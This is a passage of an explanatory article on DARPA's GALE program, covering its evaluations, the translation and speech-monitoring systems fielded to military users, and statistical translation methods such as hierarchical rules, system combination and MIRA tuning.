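After the program ended, Dorr told Boland that GALE systems could do better than humans or Google on many queries. Boland's article gives no data for this. The Phase 2 averages don't support it as a general claim, but they don't rule it out for "many" queries, because a system can average 60% of the human score and still outscore humans on some questions. The systems may also have improved by 2011.

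The time limit also matters, because a person with a deadline can read only a small number of documents, while a machine can search hundreds of thousands. Machines were therefore most likely to outperform people where the facts were scattered over many documents. This ability is useful to an intelligence office with too few linguists, but it doesn't mean the software understood the documents better than a person would.

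The comparison with Google is harder to justify. The people in the test could use search engines, so the test compared the machines with bilingual people using search engines. A search engine alone returns a list of documents, which somebody has to read before there are any facts to score. Dorr may have been thinking of a separate experiment, but the published design of the GALE test doesn't include a comparison with a search engine alone.

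### Nugget scoring today

Nuggets predate GALE. Babko-Malaya wrote in 2008 that BAE was following a method from the 2003 question-answering evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST organizes. Researchers now use nuggets to judge retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents that a search system has found.

In *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) used language models to list the nuggets and check which ones each answer contained. Across 21 topics and 45 sets of answers, the scores correlated strongly with those from a mostly manual process. They took their method from the same 2003 evaluation, so it probably resembles GALE's because the two share a source rather than because GALE influenced it.

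Some current tests are very close to distillation. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that write English reports, with citations, from machine-translated documents in several languages. In one version of their system, 96% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. That version checked its citations with the same prompts the scoring tool used, which may have raised its score. Without the check, the figure was 90%.

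GALE contributed one scoring tool to NIST's evaluations. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, a member of BBN's team, wrote software called BEwT-E, which breaks a summary into very small units of content and compares them with those in a human-written text. NIST's Text Analysis Conference used it in 2008.

### The monitoring systems

The software that reached military users did less than the distillation engines in the tests. It mainly transcribed and translated foreign news so that English speakers could search it.

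BBN's Enhanced Text and Audio Processor (eTAP) recorded Arabic television, transcribed and translated the speech, and also translated Arabic web pages. Standing searches filtered the results. An editor could read the rough English, request a human translation of anything important, and write a digest with automatic links to the sources. Robinson reports in *Soldiers Search Syntax* that a transcript and translation were ready within five minutes of a broadcast, and that one machine could monitor four channels at once. IBM's Translingual Automated Language Exploitation System (TALES) was similar and produced captions in real time.

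In 2006 Olive counted seven eTAP installations in place or planned, and two sites due to receive TALES. Robinson later put the total at a dozen systems worldwide, including some in Baghdad and the western Pacific.

Robinson credited GALE with helping US Central Command narrow 5,000 Arabic documents a week to 300 for human translation, but Olive's figures for the reduction date from May 2005, six months before the first GALE contract. eTAP was first installed in May 2004, so the reduction came from technology that GALE inherited. TALES was first delivered on December 13, 2005, only weeks after GALE work began, so it can't have owed much to GALE either.

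The reduction was 94%, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. Nobody reported how many of the other 4,700 documents contained something important that the rough translation had hidden. The software let the office take on work it couldn't do before, but didn't reduce its staff, which grew from two before May 2004, when it used only English sources, to 19 by March 2006, when it was working around the clock and answering 1,500 requests for information a year.

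GALE's contribution is easier to see at Balad, in Iraq. DARPA bought a two-channel BBN Broadcast Monitoring System for the 5th Special Forces Group there, and BBN installed it in December 2006. The unit later asked for an archive longer than 90 days, so DARPA paid BBN to extend it to a year. BBN also added the speech recognition and translation improvements from GALE's second year. The new version was working in Balad by early March 2009.

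The upgrade nearly failed because the unit's maintenance agreement had expired and BBN couldn't find anyone to pay for a new one. BBN paid for the shipping, installation and training itself, and its partner Language Weaver supplied the translation update for free. BBN also began an upgrade at US Special Operations Command in Florida and delivered 26 software licenses for an undisclosed intelligence customer.

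Robinson described the systems in the field as distilling information too, but Makhoul's list of features for the version sent to Balad includes a searchable archive, transcription and translation, not distillation. The soldiers there probably still had to search for documents and read them.

The systems put into use had older models than the ones DARPA was testing. BBN's best single Arabic speech model from Phase 3 made about 20% fewer word errors than the one in its product, but it didn't yet meet the product's requirements for speed, memory and delay.

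## The translation methods the teams built and what became of them

The phrase-based systems of 2005 translated short runs of words well but often put them in the wrong order. GALE's researchers tried to fix the word order by adding grammar to the statistical models. They also combined the output of several systems, tuned far more weights, and used a rule-based translator alongside the statistical systems. Much of this work built on ideas from before GALE.

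### Rules with gaps

David Chiang, then at the University of Maryland, showed the problem with this Chinese sentence:

*Aozhou* (Australia) *shi* (is) *yu* (with) *Beihan* (North Korea) *you* (have) *bangjiao* (diplomatic relations) *de* (that) *shaoshu guojia* (few countries) *zhiyi* (one of)

*A Hierarchical Phrase-Based Model for Statistical Machine Translation* (Chiang, 2005) gives the example of a Chinese sentence that means "Australia is one of the few countries that have diplomatic relations with North Korea". Pharaoh, a leading phrase-based system, translated it as "Australia is diplomatic relations with North Korea is one of the few countries". Most of the pieces were correct, but the two main groups were still in their Chinese order. Pharaoh's method for choosing how far to move a phrase ignored the words in it, so the system couldn't learn that a particular construction calls for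 a swap.

Chiang's solution was to let phrases contain gaps that other phrases could fill. Three rules are enough for this sentence:

- *yu* X₁ *you* X₂ → have X₂ with X₁
- X₁ *de* X₂ → the X₂ that X₁
- X₁ *zhiyi* → one of X₁

The system builds the translation from the innermost phrase outward. With *Beihan* and *bangjiao* in its gaps, the first rule produces "have diplomatic relations with North Korea". That phrase then fills a gap in the *de* rule, which puts "the few countries that" before it. The *zhiyi* rule adds "one of", and "Australia is" goes at the beginning.

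The software learned such rules from ordinary parallel text, without any grammatical labels. When one phrase pair contained a smaller one, it could replace the smaller pair with a gap. For example, it could learn "X₂ over the last X₁ years" from a Chinese phrase meaning "friendly cooperation over the last 30 years". Chiang allowed no more than two gaps in a rule, but the system still had 2.2 million rules available for one set of test sentences. The "have X₂ with X₁" rule ranked 1,752,457th among them, far below rules for the very common word *de*, so it probably affected few translations.

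Gaps also slowed the search for the best translation, because the language model had to score many more combinations of words. In Chiang (2007), *Hierarchical Phrase-Based Translation*, the most thorough search took an average of 1,455 seconds per sentence. A shortcut called cube pruning, which builds only the most promising combinations, cut this to 35 seconds and lowered BLEU by 0.3 points out of 100.

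The 2005 version of Chiang's system scored 2 BLEU points higher than Pharaoh. The 2007 version scored 1.3 to 2.9 points higher than a stronger phrase-based system on three Chinese test sets, although it was trained on only 28 million words of parallel text and the phrase-based system on 159 million.

Chiang presented the original idea in June 2005, five months before the first GALE contract, with funding from the Navy and the Defense Department. GALE joined those two in funding the 2007 paper. It then paid for wider development, in which BBN, SRI and the University of Cambridge, a member of BBN's team, each built their own hierarchical systems. According to Makhoul, BBN gained about 0.7 points in both languages by adding the context of a rule and the length of the phrases in its gaps to the information its system used.

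The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) went further with syntax-based translation. Any phrase could fill a gap in Chiang's rules, but ISI's software analyzed the grammar of the English training sentences so that each gap accepted only a certain type of phrase, such as a noun phrase. The method of extracting these rules dates from 2004, but ISI refined it under GALE. For instance, ISI divided the grammatical categories into narrower types, because phrases like "went to the store" and "going to the store" are both verb phrases but belong in different kinds of sentence. This added 0.3 points in Chinese.

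BBN compared the approaches in Rosti, Matsoukas and Schwartz (2007), *Improved Word-Level System Combination for Machine Translation*. The researchers trained six systems on the same data and tested them on NIST's 2005 material. These are the BLEU scores for the best system of each kind, and for a combination of all six:

| System | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 50.9 | 32.4 |
| Hierarchical | 52.1 | 33.8 |
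| Syntax-based | 50.2 | 35.3 |
| All six combined | 55.5 | 37.9 |

Full grammatical analysis helped in Chinese but not in Arabic, probably because Chinese needs more long-distance reordering. In Arabic, combining the systems helped more than switching from a phrase-based method to the best grammar-based one, and in Chinese it helped nearly as much as that switch did.

### Combining several translations

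System combination works because different systems tend to make different mistakes. The software takes one translation as a skeleton, which fixes the word order, and lines up the others against it word by word. Rosti and colleagues gave this example, with a dash where a system has no matching word:

| Output | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | cat | sat | – | the | mat |
| Second system | cat | sitting | on | the | mat |
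| Third system | hat | – | on | a | mat |

The software then chooses a path from left to right, taking one entry from each column. "Cat", "on" and "the" each have two of the three votes in their columns, and "mat" has all three. The second column is a three-way tie between "sat", "sitting" and nothing, so three paths have ten votes each. One of them is "cat sat on the mat", which none of the systems had produced.

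Votes alone can't break such a tie, and they sometimes join words into ungrammatical English. BBN's improved method added a language model, gave each system a weight, and tried every system's output as the skeleton. It lined up the words using the same calculation as TER, which can match a phrase even when two systems put it in different places.

The combination beat the best single system by 3.4 BLEU points in Arabic and 2.6 in Chinese, and BBN's earlier combination method by 1.0 and 1.5 points respectively.

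GALE paid for this work on combining translation systems, and its large teams made the work easier because ISI and the University of Edinburgh shared their systems' output with BBN. The idea was older than GALE. Researchers had combined translation systems by 1994 and speech recognizers by 1997, and had lined up translations word by word in 2001.

BBN later reported that the system it built for a Chinese retest scored 3 BLEU points higher on Chinese newswire than its Phase 2 system. The gain was on development data, not the official test, and Makhoul attributes it to improvements in both the individual systems and the way they were combined.

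SRI worked on the same method. In *Improving alignments for better confusion networks for combining machine translation systems*, Ayan, Zheng and Wang (2008) used synonyms to match words between outputs. Ayan had earlier worked with BBN's researchers on their first combination method. BBN also tried matching synonyms but found no improvement over its own approach.

### Tuning thousands of weights

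Researchers call each of the weighted scores in a translation system's formula a feature. In 2005, the usual method of setting the weights, minimum-error-rate training, could handle only tens of features, so researchers could not add one for every small recurring error they wanted to correct.

ISI replaced it with the Margin Infused Relaxed Algorithm (MIRA). MIRA translates a practice sentence and compares a good candidate with bad ones that the system rates highly. It then adjusts the weights toward meeting this condition:

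score(good) − score(bad) ≥ BLEU(good) − BLEU(bad)

Suppose the good candidate has a BLEU score of 0.40 and the bad one 0.25, but the system rates the bad one 0.05 higher. MIRA shifts the weights to put the good candidate ahead by 0.15, the difference between their BLEU scores. It changes the weights as little as possible and limits how much any one sentence can affect them. It repeats this over the whole practice set.

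Chiang, Knight and Wang described tests of MIRA on Chinese newswire in *11,001 New Features for Statistical Machine Translation*. Chiang had moved to ISI by then, and BBN's GALE contract partly funded the work.

| System | Features | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, old training | 11 | 36.1 |
| Hierarchical, MIRA | 61 | 37.3 |
| Hierarchical, MIRA | 10,990 | 37.6 |
| Syntax-based, old training | 25 | 39.5 |
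| Syntax-based, MIRA | 283 | 40.6 |

The hierarchical system gained 1.5 points, 1.2 from the first 50 new features and only 0.3 from nearly 11,000 more. The full set of features had raised the score by 3 points on the practice sentences, so half of that improvement didn't carry over to new text.

Some of the new features dealt with specific faults. The syntax-based system often left out "is" and "are", which may have no equivalent in the Chinese, and MIRA learned to reward rules that insert them. The system also tended to move "X said" from the beginning of a sentence to the middle or end. MIRA had learned to penalize the extra commas that came with these misplaced phrases, and the errors disappeared even though no feature addressed them directly.

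MIRA came from general research on machine learning, and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT applied it to translation before ISI published these results. In *Online Large-Margin Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, Watanabe, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) at NTT used Chiang's hierarchical approach with almost 14 million features for Arabic, and gained 0.5 points on one test set and 1.4 on another. Chiang and colleagues followed the NTT team's training method. GALE's contribution was to show that MIRA also worked in very strong Chinese systems, including a syntax-based one.

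### Correcting a rule-based translator

BBN's team included Sakhr Software, which had a rule-based system for translating Arabic. BBN tried several ways of joining that system to its own statistical one, including combining the two systems' output within noun phrases and having the statistical system choose among several Sakhr translations.

The best method was a cascade in which Sakhr's rule-based system translated the Arabic into English, and BBN's statistical system then translated that English into better English. A statistical system can learn to do this from a rule-based system's output paired with human translations of the same sentences. If the rules always produce the same awkward expression, the correction is easy to learn.

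BBN used the cascade in the Phase 3 Arabic test. Adding it to a combined system that already included the separate Sakhr and BBN translations gained more than 1 BLEU point for newswire and web text, so the improvement came from having one system correct the other. Makhoul doesn't give the cascade's effect on HTER, the measure that decided whether BBN passed.

The team also used hand-written knowledge on a smaller scale. BBN added rules to keep quotation marks and parentheses in pairs. ISI wrote a program that used grammatical knowledge to match Arabic and English words, and gained 0.7 points in its first trial. These results support Olive's view that rules and statistics could help each other, at least in Arabic.

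### Speech recognition

On the Phase 3 test material, BBN's Arabic recognizer got 9.5% of words wrong, with 6.8% in broadcast news and 12.3% in conversation. In Mandarin, where BBN counted characters instead of words, the error rate was 11.7%. Mandarin error rates differed much more between genres, with 4.6% for news and 18.7% for conversation.

Errors fell by 12 to 17% in Arabic and 5 to 9% in Mandarin on the sets BBN used to compare its Phase 2 and Phase 3 systems. Part of that progress came from having people divide the recordings into segments by hand, which would not be done for a system monitoring live television. The hand segmentation alone cut errors by 6% in Arabic and 5% in Mandarin.

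BBN combined four Arabic recognizers. The best one worked with parts of words, which suits Arabic because the language expresses words such as "and", "the" and "his" as prefixes and suffixes. A recognizer that works only with whole words needs an enormous vocabulary, and many words in the speech will still be missing from it.

DARPA wanted transcription and translation to work as a single system, and BBN tried several ways of linking them. In one, it added the speech recognizer's faulty transcripts, paired with correct English, to the translation training data so that the translator could learn to handle typical recognition errors. This improved BBN's combined measure, half the difference between TER and BLEU, by 0.4 to 0.8 points. BBN also tuned the recognizers to drop fewer words, since a translator can't recover a word missing from the transcript, but the gains were modest.

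### Shared data and software

The new methods still depended on parallel text. Strassel, Cieri and colleagues described the Linguistic Data Consortium's (LDC) plans in *Integrated Linguistic Resources for Language Exploitation Technologies*. For Phase 1 alone, LDC aimed to collect about 1,000 hours of broadcasts for each language and genre. It also planned 500,000 words of translated web text per language and 125 hours of translated broadcasts.

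That was a small addition to the total, since ISI's Chinese systems had 260 million words of parallel text by the time of the MIRA tests. It was useful because older collections consisted largely of news and official records, with few talk shows or weblogs. BBN had very few translated broadcasts but found them especially useful for Arabic speech.

Collecting the material was difficult. LDC sent samples to more than 25 Arabic transcription agencies and found only two that could do the work. It couldn't receive enough Chinese and Arabic talk shows in Philadelphia, so it built portable recorders for partners abroad, the first for a university in Hong Kong. "Data scouts" searched the web for discussions on assigned topics, such as car bombings in the Middle East.

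LDC put the same documents through several stages. Annotators transcribed and translated them, matched the words, marked the grammar, and finally labeled the facts for distillation. This let researchers study how an error at one stage affected the next. LDC intended the collections to outlast GALE and serve other researchers, but some material came with restrictions. DARPA obtained at least a million words of translated Arabic newswire from a government source for official use within the program only.

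The approach was hard to extend to other languages. By 2009 DARPA had spent more than eight years and millions of dollars on parallel text for Arabic broadcast news, first through TIDES and then GALE, according to *Machine Translation for Government Applications* (Jones, Shen and Herzog, 2009). The military also needed translation for languages such as Pashto and Dari, and for many languages no comparable collection existed. Jones and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory instead built systems for narrow subjects, typically with a tenth to a hundredth of the data.

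Companies had far more English text than the GALE teams, and SRI used data from two of them in its system for the 2007 GALE test. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses with Structured and Web-Based Language Models* (Wang, Stolcke and Zheng, 2007) reports that the system's main language model was trained on about 5 billion words. SRI added word-sequence counts that Google had released from a trillion words of web pages, and others that Yahoo had taken from recent news. Together with SRI's own grammar-based models, these counts raised BLEU by up to 1.6 points.

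The main shared software was Moses, an open-source translation system from the University of Edinburgh. Edinburgh used GALE money to make Moses store its translation and language models more compactly, search faster, and handle rules with gaps. European Union research projects also funded Moses. Edinburgh researchers later added MIRA, as Hasler, Haddow and Koehn explain in *Margin Infused Relaxed Algorithm for Moses*. This gave Moses users a training method that GALE had helped to develop.

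### From GALE to neural translation

DARPA followed GALE with a five-year program called Broad Operational Language Translation (BOLT). GALE had dealt mainly with formal Arabic and Chinese, but BOLT's researchers were to translate dialects, slang, emails and text messages. Boland reported that they would also develop a way to search documents in several languages using English, and try to teach machines what words mean through robots' sight and touch. MADCAT, the program for captured paper documents, used GALE's translation tools directly.

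Neural networks, which later replaced the methods described above, had a small part in GALE. The French laboratory LIMSI used neural language models in its speech recognizers for BBN's team, and Cambridge used neural networks to analyze sound. In 2014, with funding from BOLT, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at BBN used a neural network to predict each English word from the preceding English words and the nearby foreign words. They put it inside a hierarchical translation system, which still relied on rules with gaps.

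Google began replacing its statistical translator with a fully neural one in 2016, starting with Chinese to English. In a fully neural system, one network learns the whole task, including word order, from pairs of sentences, without a table of phrases or rules with gaps. General-purpose language models can now translate too, without a separate translation system.

GALE's data has remained more useful than its software. Researchers can train neural translators on the same parallel text and can still use the checked reference translations to score output from any kind of system.
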